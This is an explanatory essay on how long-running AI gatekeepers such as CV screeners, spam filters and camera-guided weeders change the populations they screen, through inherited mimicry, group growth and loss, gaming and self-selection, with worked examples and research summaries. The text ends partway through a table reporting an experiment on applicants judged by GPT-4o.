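# How AI gatekeepers change the populations they screen

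## What an AI gatekeeper is and how screening can change a population

An AI gatekeeper is a trained model (a program that derives its rules from examples) that decides which subjects get access to a resource. The subjects may be job applicants, incoming emails, web pages competing for a place in search results, or plants that a weeding machine spares or destroys. The screened population is all the subjects that the gatekeeper judges over time. Most discussion of automated screening concerns whether the model judges each subject correctly. A separate question is how a gatekeeper that stays in place for years affects the subjects that arrive later.

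*Key findings*, a report by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator, describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 apprentice and graduate roles in its annual recruitment drive. Employers in the report use software to score and rank CVs, usually before any recruiter has dealt with the applicant. Suppose this company uses a trained model to score CVs. A feature is a measurable property of a subject that the model's judgment depends on, such as how closely a CV's wording matches the job advertisement. Target quality is what the operator wants to find, here the ability to do the job, which a CV does not show directly. Selection pressure is the difference in access between subjects that have a feature and subjects that lack it. If 3% of applicants with matching wording get an interview and 1% of the others do, the selection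 pressure on matching wording is two percentage points.

Some employers also start with yes-or-no "kill questions", such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the country. The ICO does not count the outcome as a decision, because the software only enforces a static rule. Such rules also exert selection pressure, but the operator chose them and knows what they are. A trained model learns its features from data, and the operator may never find out which ones matter.

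Employers know that the features they screen for don't always match the quality they want. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a study of applicants' attitudes, cites a 2021 survey of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Of those with a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants. In the same survey, 88% agreed that qualified candidates are screened out because their résumés do not match the job description exactly.

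### How much screening AI gatekeepers do today

Estimates of AI use in hiring depend heavily on who asks and what counts as use. SHRM, the American association of human resources (HR) professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. It found that 39% had AI in their HR function and 27% used it in recruiting. Among the largest organisations, 60% had AI in HR. In *87% of Employers Use AI to Hire*, O'Bannon (2026) reports a Resume Genius finding that 87% of hiring managers use AI in at least one part of recruitment. SHRM's figure seems the better guide, because the Resume Genius figure counts any use by an individual manager and the firm sells résumé tools, which gives it a commercial interest in the subject.

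Even 27% probably overstates the amount of screening. In a survey of German HR departments reported in *Der Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im HR-Bereich* (Hennrich and Schaller, 2025), 70% of the firms that used AI in recruiting used it to write job advertisements and 55% to place them, neither of which involves a decision about an applicant. *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, in The Brussels Times, cites Eurostat figures showing that only 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose in 2025, and 11.8% used it to analyse written language.

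The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), based on conversations with over 30 employers, concludes that many of them probably rely on automated decisions without meaningful human involvement. The employers volunteered, so the finding is a poor basis for a national estimate. Overall, a minority of employers seem to screen applicants with trained models, and large employers do so more often.

Email is different because a few providers filter most of it. Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day for malware and phishing, according to its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). It flagged 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flagged 8.3B Phishing Emails in Q1 as QR Codes, CAPTCHAs Rise* (2026). Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated product page, states that Gmail's AI-enhanced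 filter blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute and stops more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These are the companies' own figures, and Google can base the 99.9% only on the bad mail it knows about.

Web search is similarly concentrated. A few engines rank pages for most readers, and they also rely on trained models. Concentration makes selection pressure more uniform. A sender faces the same pressure in reaching any Gmail user, while a job applicant may face a different model, or none, at each employer.

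### Three conditions for lasting change

Screening has a lasting effect on a population when the subjects differ in some trait, the difference affects their access, and the traits of those that pass carry over to the next round. Traits can carry over through genes, copying, templates or members who stay. The extent of this carry-over is called transmission.

The conditions come from evolutionary biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory. The principles apply beyond organisms because Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open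 and allowed for cultural inheritance. He also pointed out that selection does not need scarcity. If two strains of bacteria have surplus nutrients and one divides faster, their proportions will still change. A spam filter resembles that case because, unlike the company with 100 roles, it has no fixed number of places to fill.

Without transmission, a round of screening sorts applicants but doesn't change who applies next or how. The company's 100 recruits may look quite unlike its 10,000 applicants, but if next year's school leavers know nothing about who got in, they will send in the same mix of CVs and the model will sort them in the same way. Once applicants can see successful CVs or hear which wording worked, this year's result begins to shape next year's applications.

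The three conditions are a good guide to whether a population will change, but they have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects counterexamples of two kinds. A population can meet the conditions and stay the same, for example when each type does best while it is rare and the mix settles at a balance. The philosopher Samir Okasha noted another exception, which has a counterpart in hiring. Suppose that some applicants with polished CVs pass often but show their CVs to nobody, while others publish theirs as templates and rarely pass. Polish then helps applicants on average, and others copy it, but its success need not make it more common. For success to spread a trait, the subjects that pass must also be the ones that others copy. A population can also change without meeting the conditions, for example when every type leaves the same number of successors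 but one type goes through its cycle twice as fast.

### Four routes by which a population changes

Screening can change a biological population through inheritance, because survivors reproduce and their offspring resemble them. For example, weeds that look like the crop escape weeding and set seed, which botanists call crop mimicry. A population can also change without any individual changing, because groups grow or leave. Subjects that the gatekeeper admits stay and attract others like them, while those it refuses give up. Replicator dynamics, a model in which a type's share of the population grows when that type does better than average, describes this second process.

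Subjects can also change themselves. A rejected applicant may rewrite a CV, which is gaming if it changes a feature without changing the target quality. Another may take a course and learn the skill the job requires. This is improvement, because the feature changes as a result of higher target quality. The gatekeeper may give both applicants the same score. The remaining route is copying, in which newcomers imitate whatever passed before them. Several routes often operate at once. Spammers, for example, both alter their own messages and copy those that got through.

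An equation by the geneticist George Price separates selection from changes that subjects undergo between rounds. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it reads

W ΔZ = Cov(wᵢ, zᵢ) + E(wᵢ Δzᵢ).

For a gatekeeper, let zᵢ be 1 if subject i has the feature and 0 if it does not, so that ΔZ is the change in the feature's share of the population. Let wᵢ be the number of subjects in the next round that descend from subject i by birth, return or imitation, and let W be the average wᵢ. The covariance term is large when subjects with the feature leave more successors than the rest. The other term is the average difference between subjects and their successors, weighted by the number of successors. Inheritance, the growth of groups and copying all work through the covariance. An applicant who returns with a rewritten CV contributes to the other term, because the returning applicant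 counts as a successor that differs from the original. That term can change the population's makeup even when everyone returns and all subjects leave the same number of successors.

### A worked example

Suppose half of 100 subjects have a certain feature. The gatekeeper passes 60% of those with the feature and 40% of those without it, so 30 of the first group and 20 of the second get through. Of the 50 that passed, 60% have the feature.

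If the next 100 arrivals copy that mix, 60 have the feature and 36 of them pass, while 40 lack it and 16 of them pass. The share of passers with the feature rises to 36 out of 52, or 69%. Each round multiplies the odds of having the feature by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so if the odds start even, they are 1.5 to the power t after t rounds. After five rounds they are about 7.6 to 1, a share of 88%.

The table shows the feature's share among new arrivals at three levels of transmission. In the middle column, half of the arrivals copy those who passed, and the other half come from outside with the original even mix.

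| Rounds completed | All arrivals copy the passers | Half copy them | None copy them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 55% | 50% |
| 2 | 69% | 57% | 50% |
| 3 | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| 4 | 84% | 59% | 50% |
| 5 | 88% | 59% | 50% |

The selection pressure is 20 percentage points throughout the table. With full copying, the share of the population with the feature approaches 100%, and with half copying it levels off just above 59%. Measuring the gatekeeper's bias in a single round is therefore not enough to predict how far the population will move.

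A gatekeeper's strictness does not by itself affect the shift, which depends only on the ratio of the pass rates. If the company with 10,000 applications hired 60 people from one half of the applicants and 40 from the other, the shift would be the same, although the pass rates would be 1.2% and 0.8%. Larger ratios change a population very quickly. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, and calculates that the weaker type would become ten times rarer in 2.3 generations if nothing opposed the process. At a ratio of 1.5, a tenfold change in the odds takes between five and six rounds.

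Now suppose the feature is unrelated to target quality, and half of the subjects are capable whether or not they have it. After five rounds of full copying, half of the arrivals are still capable, but the overall pass rate has risen from 50% to about 58%. An operator who watched only the model's output would wrongly conclude that the arrivals had improved. The feature also becomes less useful for telling subjects apart as it spreads, and is no use for this once everyone has it.

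If a gatekeeper selects for a feature that indicates quality at the outset, average quality will rise as the feature spreads, provided the quality spreads with it. But a template copies the wording of a good CV without the experience it described, so the wording indicates less as more people use the template.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once people use it as a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. The law covers at least two different failures. The first can arise from chance error alone. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Height is only imperfectly related to ability, so the tallest players will usually not be the best. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On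 Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the damage is slight. If extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, then among the highest scorers a higher score goes with less of what the operator wanted. The second failure occurs when people learn what the measure is and deliberately game it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020), a set of case studies, calls this adversarial Goodhart. An operator can correct for chance error by trusting high scores less, and past data can indicate how much less. Past data are a much weaker guide to deliberate gaming, because the people being measured also respond to the correction.

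In the worked example, transmission alone turns a constant bias into a changed population. The example fits neither description neatly, because the gatekeeper's errors are no larger in the fifth round than in the first and the outcome does not depend on anyone intending to deceive it. The same change can therefore occur among subjects that cannot intend anything.

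## Selection by inheritance: weeds and image classifiers

Some weeds have come to look like the crops they grow among, even though they cannot know that anyone is screening them. A farmer who weeds by eye pulls up the plants that look different from the crop, and the survivors pass on their appearance, so weeding meets the three conditions for lasting change.

In camera-guided weeding, a trained model replaces the farmer in telling weeds from crops. Cameras on a sprayer boom or a drone photograph the field, an image classifier (a model that sorts pictures into categories) labels the plants as crop or weed, and the machine treats the weeds. There is good historical evidence from hand weeding on whether weeds will evolve to escape such machines, as well as one directly relevant experiment, but very little evidence from fields.

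### Crop mimicry

Botanists also call crop mimicry Vavilovian mimicry, after Nikolai Vavilov, the Russian plant geneticist who described how weeds adapted to early farming. In this kind of mimicry, the model is the crop (not a trained model), the mimic is the weed, and the operator is whatever tells the two apart and removes the weed.

The operator can be a very simple machine. Common vetch usually has rounded seeds, but a flat-seeded form became a contaminant of lentils because winnowing and sorting could not separate its seeds from the crop. When botanists crossed the flat-seeded form with the round-seeded one, the second generation had about three round-seeded plants for each flat-seeded one, the ratio a single gene would produce. False flax, a weed of flax fields, had to match its crop in more ways. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science*, a review of weed genetics, describes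 it as similar to cultivated flax in appearance, time to maturity and seed size.

In both cases the weed came to match the crop in the features that determined its survival, but the flat seeds were still vetch, which the farmer did not want.

### Barnyard grass in rice

Barnyard grass (*Echinochloa crus-galli*), a weed of rice paddies, is the best-documented case. A team from Zhejiang University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Washington University in St. Louis compared the genomes of plants that mimic rice with those of plants that do not. The common form sprawls along the ground and usually has red stems, while the mimic grows upright and has green stems, like rice, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Hiding in plain sight*.

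The team first had to show that these differences were inherited. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry*, an account from inside the project, describes how the researchers grew more than 800 samples from across China in one experimental paddy in 2017, with three replicates of each, and repeated the trial in 2018 with about 250 of them. Because the plants shared a field, lasting differences between samples probably came from their genes rather than local soil or water.

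The mimics' side shoots, called tillers, grow close to vertical, which makes the seedlings look like rice. Their genomes indicate that they evolved from the non-mimetic population of the Yangtze basin as recently as 1,000 years ago. They also lost much of their genetic variation in a bottleneck, a period when few plants left descendants. The regions of the genome that showed signs of selection contained 87 genes that probably affect plant architecture, including LAZY1, a key gene controlling tiller angle.

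Those 87 genes are best treated as candidates. When selection spreads one version of a gene, the neighbouring DNA spreads with it and leaves a stretch with unusually little variation. A gene can lie in such a stretch without having been selected itself, and a bottleneck can produce similar patterns by chance. The team has been crossing mimetic and non-mimetic plants to find out which genes produce the resemblance.

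Researchers also cannot tell from a genome who or what did the selecting. The case for hand weeding rests partly on timing. The mimic appeared around the Song dynasty, when the population was growing fast and a quick-maturing rice from Southeast Asia allowed two harvests a year, so farmers may have weeded more intensively. Upright growth could have helped the grass compete for light among dense rice, even without weeding. The green stems are harder to explain by competition for light, and they fit well with farmers pulling up whatever looked different.

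The mimic has never become widespread in the southern Mississippi valley, the main rice region of the United States. Kenneth Olsen, a co-author of the genome study, speculates in Washington University in St. Louis' article that mechanised farming there puts less pressure on weeds to look like rice. One region is weak evidence, and the mimic may have had fewer chances to establish itself there. If Olsen is right, camera-guided weeding would restore visual selection to fields where mechanisation had largely removed it.

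### Ryegrass selected for resemblance to wheat

The closest test of that possibility is in Coleman's (2024) University of Sydney doctoral thesis, *Opportunities and constraints for image-based weed recognition in large-scale production systems*. It reports two generations of selection on annual ryegrass (*Lolium rigidum*) for resemblance to wheat. The plants' form shifted towards that of wheat, and the change had a heritability (h²) of 0.43. The thesis presents this as the first experimental demonstration of its kind.

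Guy Coleman described the method while the work was still preliminary, in *Weed Look-Alikes Could Pose Threat to Camera-Based Weed Detection*, an article from the American weed-management network GROW. The team worked in a greenhouse with an algorithm trained to label each plant as wheat or annual ryegrass. After each round of image-based selection, they crossed ryegrass plants and recorded how the population's physical traits changed. Using an algorithm matters because a classifier may depend on features that a breeder choosing by eye would not notice.

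The experiment is good evidence that ryegrass has inherited variation in its resemblance to wheat and that selection can act on it quickly. It is much weaker evidence about the speed of change on a farm, since a greenhouse keeps out stray pollen and seed from earlier years. Heritability also doesn't measure how many more ryegrass plants a weeding machine would miss. Measuring that would require comparing the same classifier's errors on the selected line and on a line bred for equally long without selection.

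Classifiers make errors that selection can act on. In a separate chapter on growth stages, Coleman found significant confusion between visually similar classes in deep-learning detection models. Weeds also vary widely. According to *Current status of community resources and priorities for weed genomics research*, many species produce tens of thousands of seeds per plant and breed with unrelated neighbours, so their populations keep existing variants and generate many new mutations. DPIRD, Western Australia's agriculture department, reports that dense stands of annual ryegrass can produce up to 45,000 seeds per square metre under ideal conditions.

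### How quickly a fixed classifier could lose accuracy

Plant breeders predict the result of one generation of selection with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S.

S, the selection differential, is the average trait value of the plants that breed minus the average of the whole population before selection. R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on. In Price's equation, S is the covariance term divided by the average number of successors, and h² measures transmission. When h² is 0.43, offspring keep 43% of their parents' advantage.

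Suppose a weed's crop-likeness follows a normal distribution, and a fixed classifier spares every plant more than two standard deviations above the original average. At first it spares 2.3% of the weeds, and those plants are on average 2.37 standard deviations above the original average. The next generation's average therefore rises by 0.43 × 2.37, or about 1.02 standard deviations. The cut-off is now only 0.98 standard deviations above the average, so about 16% of the weeds pass it. A generation later, about 37% do.

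| Generation | Average crop-likeness (standard deviations above the original mean) | Selection differential S | Weeds spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.37 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.02 | 37% |
| 3 | 2.11 | 0.73 | 54% |
| 4 | 2.42 | 0.55 | 66% |

Although the classifier's rule stays the same, the weed population changes fastest at the start, when the classifier is most accurate and the few survivors are most unusual. The change slows later because once the classifier misses most of the weeds, it selects only weakly among them.

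The calculation assumes a normally distributed trait, constant variance and heritability, and breeding only among the spared plants. Each assumption is doubtful in a field. Strong selection tends to reduce genetic variation, which slows change in later generations. Uneven soil, water and shade add differences that plants do not inherit, so heritability would probably be lower than in a greenhouse. At a heritability of 0.2, the classifier would miss about 6% of the weeds after one generation instead of 16%.

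### What slows the change in fields

Many weeds leave seeds in the soil that germinate years later, which slows change in the population. If half of next year's seedlings came from seed shed before the machine arrived, the classifier would miss about 9% of the weeds after one generation. For annual ryegrass, however, DPIRD reports that less than 1% of viable seed carries over in undisturbed soil after late winter, so nearly every seedling comes from the most recent survivors.

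Incoming pollen has a similar effect. If spared plants received all their pollen from unselected plants elsewhere, selection would act only through the mothers, so the response would halve and the classifier would miss about 7% after one generation. This protection would weaken if neighbouring farms used the same classifier, because their pollen would come from plants that had survived the same screening.

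Some weeds also escape for reasons unrelated to their looks, perhaps because a crop leaf hides them. Suppose that 5% of the weeds below the cut-off survive this way. They would outnumber the true lookalikes by about two to one and produce most of the next generation, so the classifier would mistake only 4.5% of that generation for crop. The farmer has more weeds in the first year, but they evolve more slowly.

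The machine's design can also affect selection. Rothamsted Research, a British agricultural institute, helped train Bosch cameras to recognise black-grass, a weed of cereals. According to Food Online (2025), the system sprays areas where black-grass is visible rather than targeting individual plants, so a wheat-like plant with conspicuous neighbours gets sprayed too. This should weaken selection on the appearance of individual plants, although a patch made up entirely of lookalikes could still escape.

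Mimicry may also have drawbacks, such as slower growth or fewer seeds, which would favour ordinary weeds wherever the classifier was not in use. *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* lists this as an open question for barnyard grass, along with whether the grass is now losing its resemblance to rice and what part herbicides play. If mimicry does have drawbacks, pausing the visual selection might undo some of the change.

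### Better sensors or more varied weeding

Eugene Law, a weed ecologist at Ohio State University, is more optimistic about the machines. In the GROW article, he points out that they do not get tired or bored, so they should make fewer errors than people at a repetitive task. Most current algorithms rely on leaf shape, colour and texture, as human weeders do, but sensors can add infrared or multispectral images. A weed that looks like wheat to the eye may reflect other wavelengths differently than wheat does.

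Fewer errors would help the farmer, but under the assumptions of the worked example they would not delay mimicry for long. A classifier that spared only 0.1% of weeds at the start would spare 5%, 22% and 43% in the next three generations. This is a delay of less than one generation compared with the classifier that began at 2.3%, because the rarer survivors are even more crop-like and pass on a larger advantage. The comparison somewhat overstates how fast the weeds would adapt, because a population reduced a thousandfold may contain no suitable survivors, and the normal distribution is least reliable at such extremes.

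Adding wavelengths seems more promising than improving accuracy alone, especially where all the weeds differ from the crop in a trait that varies little among them. Selection then has little variation to act on. If the weeds do vary in how they reflect infrared light, and their offspring inherit those differences, the same process can begin again with the new trait.

Law also notes that programmers and users must decide which way the machine should err. Mimicry worsens this trade-off. If wheat averages four standard deviations on the scale above, with the same spread as the weeds, the original cut-off would destroy 2.3% of the wheat. After two generations, an operator who raised the cut-off until the machine again missed only 2.3% of the weeds would destroy 37% of the wheat.

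Another proposal is to change the crop. *Genetic colouring could unlock robotic weeding* (King, 2024) reports a suggestion by the plant geneticist Michael Palmgren and colleagues in Copenhagen to give crops subtle changes in colour through mutation. A camera with a trained model could then tell them from their wild and weedy relatives. This would make the crop look different from its mimics in one step, but some weedy relatives can interbreed with the crop and could acquire the colour change that way.

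Coleman doubts that any detection system will be immune to mimicry. He argues in GROW that if hand weeding produced mimicry in barnyard grass, algorithms could too, and he worries that farmers will use them more often and over much larger areas. He advises against ever relying on a single method of control, and adds that a farm still has only one selector if the same algorithm directs both its tilling and its spraying.

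A second method that killed 90% of the weeds that survived the classifier, regardless of their looks, would leave far fewer weeds, but the remaining ones would be just as crop-like on average. To slow mimicry, the other methods have to replace the classifier in some seasons or kill mimics at a higher rate than other weeds. WeedSmart, an Australian industry programme that advises farmers, comes close to this when it recommends frequent changes in the type of selection. It warns that ryegrass starts to respond when farmers repeat a practice for four or five years in a row.

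### Evidence from working farms

There seems to be no documented field case of a weed evolving to evade an image classifier. The nearest modern parallel is harvest weed seed control, in which machinery captures or destroys weed seeds during harvest. It only works on seeds still on the plant, so weeds that drop their seeds early escape. Country News' *Managing the irony of harvest weed seed control* reports a population that had shifted towards early shedding under this pressure, which helps the plants evade the machinery even though they do not resemble the crop.

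Experiments support the idea that such timing can evolve. AHRI, an Australian herbicide-resistance research group, describes in *Early flowering wild radish paradox* how Michael Ashworth selected wild radish for early flowering over five generations. Early flowering could let the plants shed seed before harvest. It also leaves them less time to grow, which probably makes them weaker competitors and reduces their seed production. Those disadvantages would limit the trait's spread but not prevent it.

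The lack of a field case for image classifiers is only mildly reassuring, because the technology is recent and the change would be easy to miss. A machine that misclassifies a weed as wheat leaves it out of the weed count, so the count could fall while these weeds spread. A farmer would need to inspect the plants the machine had spared to detect the mimics.

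## Groups that grow, shrink or stop applying

The ryegrass population changed through inheritance, but groups can also grow or shrink without any member changing. For example, listeners whose taste a music service predicts well may stay and invite friends, while listeners it serves badly may leave. The service then has a different audience and collects different data, even though nobody's taste has changed.

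Other people never apply, because they expect the gatekeeper to reject them or because they dislike how it judges. Theorists have worked out both processes in some detail, but there is much less evidence from real services and employers.

### The replicator equation

The standard description of how groups' shares change is the replicator equation:

dpₖ/dt = pₖ(Fₖ − F̄).

Here pₖ is group k's share of the population, Fₖ is its fitness (its growth rate per member), and F̄ is the population's average fitness. A group's share rises when its fitness is above average, in proportion to that advantage and to its current share. A group can gain members and still lose share if the others grow faster.

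When a population changes in rounds, a group's new share is its old share multiplied by its success rate and divided by the average success rate, as in the 60/40 example.

In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) derive the equation from how users of a recommendation service behave. Each user receives λ predictions a day. The user invites a peer from the same group with probability α after each accurate prediction, and leaves with probability β after any prediction. The group then grows at a rate of λ(α × accuracy − β).

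Suppose users receive three predictions a day, with a 1% chance of bringing in a friend after each accurate one and a 0.85% chance of leaving after each prediction, accurate or not. A group with 90% accuracy grows by 0.15% a day, and a group with 80% accuracy shrinks by 0.15% a day. If the groups start out equal in size, after two years the first has tripled and the second has shrunk to a third, so the first makes up 90% of users. The chance of leaving is the same in both groups, so it affects the total number of users but has almost no effect on each group's share.

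Saig and Rosenfeld also derive the same equation for content producers who copy more profitable rivals, and for a firm that shifts its advertising budget towards the campaigns that bring in the most revenue.

### When accuracy decides which groups grow

In Saig and Rosenfeld's model, a group's fitness is the classifier's accuracy on that group. The groups compete because they all share a single classifier, and a rule that suits one group may work poorly for another.

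In the simplest case, the operator trains a classifier once and never updates it. Suppose it is right about 95% of group A and 80% of group B. With equal numbers in each group, its overall accuracy is 87.5%. Once A makes up 90% of users, overall accuracy is 93.5%, and it approaches 95% as B disappears. Overall accuracy rises only because the population has become easier to predict, and no user gets better predictions than before. Under the replicator equation, overall accuracy rises at a rate equal to the variance in accuracy between groups, so it keeps rising until the classifier is equally accurate for all remaining groups.

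Retraining may not help group B, because each new dataset contains fewer of its members. Saig and Rosenfeld analyse an ideal learner with unlimited data and computing power that always finds the most accurate rule for the current mix of users. They prove that overall accuracy never falls when this learner retrains, and that if each group has a different best rule, every stable outcome has only one group left. Several groups can coexist at a point of balance, but any small disturbance pushes the population away from it.

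A case with only two possible rules shows why. One rule is right about 95% of A and 75% of B, and the other is right about 75% of A and 95% of B. The learner picks whichever rule is more accurate overall. If A has 51% of the users, that is the first rule, and A grows. If A has 49%, it is the second, and B grows. An even split can last only if nothing disturbs it. In one of the paper's own examples, which has many possible rules, accuracy is about 97% for A and about 78% for B when A makes up 70% of the population.

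The general proof extends this reasoning. For any one rule, overall accuracy is a straight-line function of the groups' shares. The ideal learner always chooses the most accurate rule for the current mix, so its accuracy follows the highest of these lines, which together form a curve that sags in the middle. Overall accuracy therefore peaks where one group has taken over, and growth in proportion to accuracy moves the population towards such a peak. Which group takes over can depend on the starting mix. In the two-rule case, B would have taken over if it had started with a few more members.

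### How imperfect learning can keep groups together

In practice, learning algorithms have limited data and usually optimise a stand-in for accuracy. Saig and Rosenfeld found that these imperfections can let groups coexist stably, because one group's data may correct errors the algorithm would make about another.

One of the paper's constructions uses hinge loss, a common training objective that penalises mistakes more heavily the further they fall on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. Hinge loss tends to bias the classifier against the class that is rarer in the data. If most members of group A are positive cases and most members of group B are negative cases, training on either group alone produces a biased classifier, but the two biases cancel in a mixed population. When A grows slightly beyond the balance, B's decline lowers accuracy for A more than A's own growth raises it,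 so the mix returns to the balance. The paper includes similar constructions for small training sets and for models that memorise their data.

The next experiment tested the effect of memorisation on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. One group of images had four times as many even digits as odd ones, and the other had the opposite ratio. In each group, 20% of the more common digits were given a wrong label. Each group thus had unreliable labels for its common digits, while the other group had fewer but reliable labels for the same digits. Over 50 repetitions, a neural network trained on the mixture produced a stable balance with 80.4% accuracy for the groups. The wrong labels capped accuracy at 84%. The network reached 98.7% on its training data, which suggests that it had memorised many of the wrong labels.

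The other experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs, with the original images as one group and their mirror images as the other. When both groups were present in equal numbers, accuracy was 93.5% for each, compared with 92.6% for either group on its own. Both would therefore do better together, but the balance was unstable, and in simulations one group took over. Overall accuracy would fall as this happened, unlike in the ideal case.

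As a remedy, Saig and Rosenfeld propose training as if the population had drifted in the opposite direction. If the target is an even split and A has grown to 60%, the operator weights the examples so that A counts for 40% and B for 60%. In the CIFAR-10 simulation, this kept both groups in the population. The operator has to know which group each user belongs to and roughly where the balance lies, and has to act before the smaller group is gone.

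Both experiments used real images, but the groups were artificial and the growth was simulated. The experiments are good evidence that training details can determine whether groups coexist, but they don't show how often real users leave because of inaccurate predictions.

### What rising or equal accuracy can hide

In the example of the classifier trained once, accuracy rose entirely because of the loss of group B. An operator who sees accuracy rise after each update will probably conclude that the service is getting better for its users. To detect such a loss, the operator needs separate accuracy figures for each group and must also track the size of each group.

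Equal accuracy across groups can mislead in a similar way. Auditors often treat it as a sign of fairness, but Saig and Rosenfeld show that it holds at every equilibrium of their model, because a remaining group that received better predictions than another would still be growing. In the example, an audit at the start would find a gap of 15 percentage points between A and B, while an audit after B had left would find none. Saig and Rosenfeld therefore ask whether a system looks fair today because some groups left in the past.

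Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Some groups tolerate more errors than others, perhaps because they have no alternative. Suppose group A receives 90% accuracy and its members need at least 88% to stay, while group B receives 80% and needs only 70%. If fitness is accuracy above the minimum, B's is 10 points and A's is 2, so B gradually replaces A and the overall accuracy of a fixed classifier falls towards 80%.

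The predictions about extinction concern the very long run, and Saig and Rosenfeld point out that the predictions don't include a timetable. Their model also leaves out newcomers who join regardless of how well the service treats their group. An earlier model by Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues included a strong, balanced inflow of such newcomers, which can keep the mix of groups stable, as outside arrivals did in the 60/40 example. A service that advertises widely may therefore keep groups that it would lose if it relied on word of mouth.

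### Subjects that only want to pass

The assumption that accuracy drives growth fits people who want a correct answer, such as patients seeking a diagnosis or listeners seeking music they like, but not people who want to be accepted whether or not they should be. Spammers benefit when a filter mistakes spam for ordinary mail, and unqualified applicants benefit when a screener mistakenly offers them an interview.

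*Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting* (2024) describes users of this second sort, who want a positive classification but cannot alter their data. They choose among several services, using those that accept them and stopping altogether if none does. In that setting, a group's fitness depends on how often it passes, as in the 60/40 example.

Which group grows can depend on whether members want to be judged correctly or want to pass. Suppose a gatekeeper judges 90% of one group correctly and passes 20% of it, while it judges 70% of another group correctly and passes half of it. The first group grows if members want correct judgments, but the second grows if they want to pass, and the gatekeeper then screens more and more of the subjects it judges less accurately.

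### Deciding whether to apply

Many job applicants weigh whether applying is worth the trouble. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) models this decision. A firm screens candidates with a classifier, gives those who pass an accurate test, such as a trial period, and hires everyone who passes the test. If the job is worth 1 to a candidate and the test costs them c, a qualified candidate who reaches the test gains 1 − c and an unqualified one loses c.

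Candidates do not know whether they are qualified or whether they will pass the screen. They do know the classifier's precision for their group, which the firm or an auditor publishes. Precision is the proportion of those passing the screen who turn out to be qualified. The expected gain from applying is

P(pass) × (precision − c),

so candidates apply when precision is at least c. If the test costs 0.7, members of a group with 75% precision apply and members of a group with 65% precision stay away. The chance of passing the screen has no effect on the decision, because in the model an application costs nothing and a rejected candidate loses nothing. Real applications take time, so a low pass rate would probably deter people as well.

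A firm that understands this can influence who applies, sometimes in ways that look generous. Suppose 40% of a group is qualified and the test costs 0.7. A strict screen might raise precision to 80%, and the group would apply. If the classifier passed everyone in the group, precision would fall to 40% and nobody would apply. An auditor checking the classifier on past data would find that it passed 100% of the group, even though the group had stopped applying.

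The firm can do this without disliking any group. Horowitz and colleagues prove that if the qualified share of every group is below c, a flexible enough classifier trained for accuracy on its eventual applicants will leave only one group applying, the one whose members it can judge most accurately.

They tested the idea on two standard datasets with simulated decisions about applying. On Adult, which contains census records that they grouped by race, an ordinary classifier was 85.2% accurate on those who applied when the test cost was 0.7, and an average of 3.0 of the four groups applied. A classifier trained to anticipate applicants' decisions was 91.1% accurate, with an average of 1.1 groups applying. On Bank, which they grouped by occupation, the same change reduced the number of applying groups from 5.4 to 1.8 out of ten. Ignoring applicants' decisions can also leave no applicants, as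 happened on Bank with the ordinary classifier when the test cost was 0.8.

Horowitz and colleagues propose requiring the classifier to pass the same proportion of each group. If qualified people are also equally likely to pass in every group, the groups apply in order of how many of their members are qualified, and the firm can no longer choose freely among them. A government could bring in a group further down the order by subsidising its test costs. In the experiments, however, some qualified people still did not apply when pass rates were equal.

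The model is best read as showing what a firm could do, because few applicants have precision figures for people like themselves, and a firm would need a good estimate of how applicants respond. Applicants may also react simply to being judged by an AI.

### An experiment on applying to a language model

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) tested that reaction with 1,191 people in the United Kingdom, about half of them women. Each participant first did timed addition problems, then wrote a short application about their motivation, their strategy and how well they thought they had done. They then chose whether to apply under each of four evaluation methods, shown in random order. Applying paid £16 if their application ranked first of four and nothing otherwise, while not applying paid a guaranteed £4, so the two options were worth the same on average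 to someone with a one-in-four chance of winning.

The evaluators were GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and human participants acting as employers. In the two mixed methods, one type of evaluator gave the final score after seeing the other's.

| Who gives the final score | Men applying | Women applying |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Human, after seeing GPT-4o's score | 32.4% | 31.0% |
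| GPT-4o, after seeing the human's score | 31.0% | 29.8% |
| GPT-4o | 30.0% | 28.8% |

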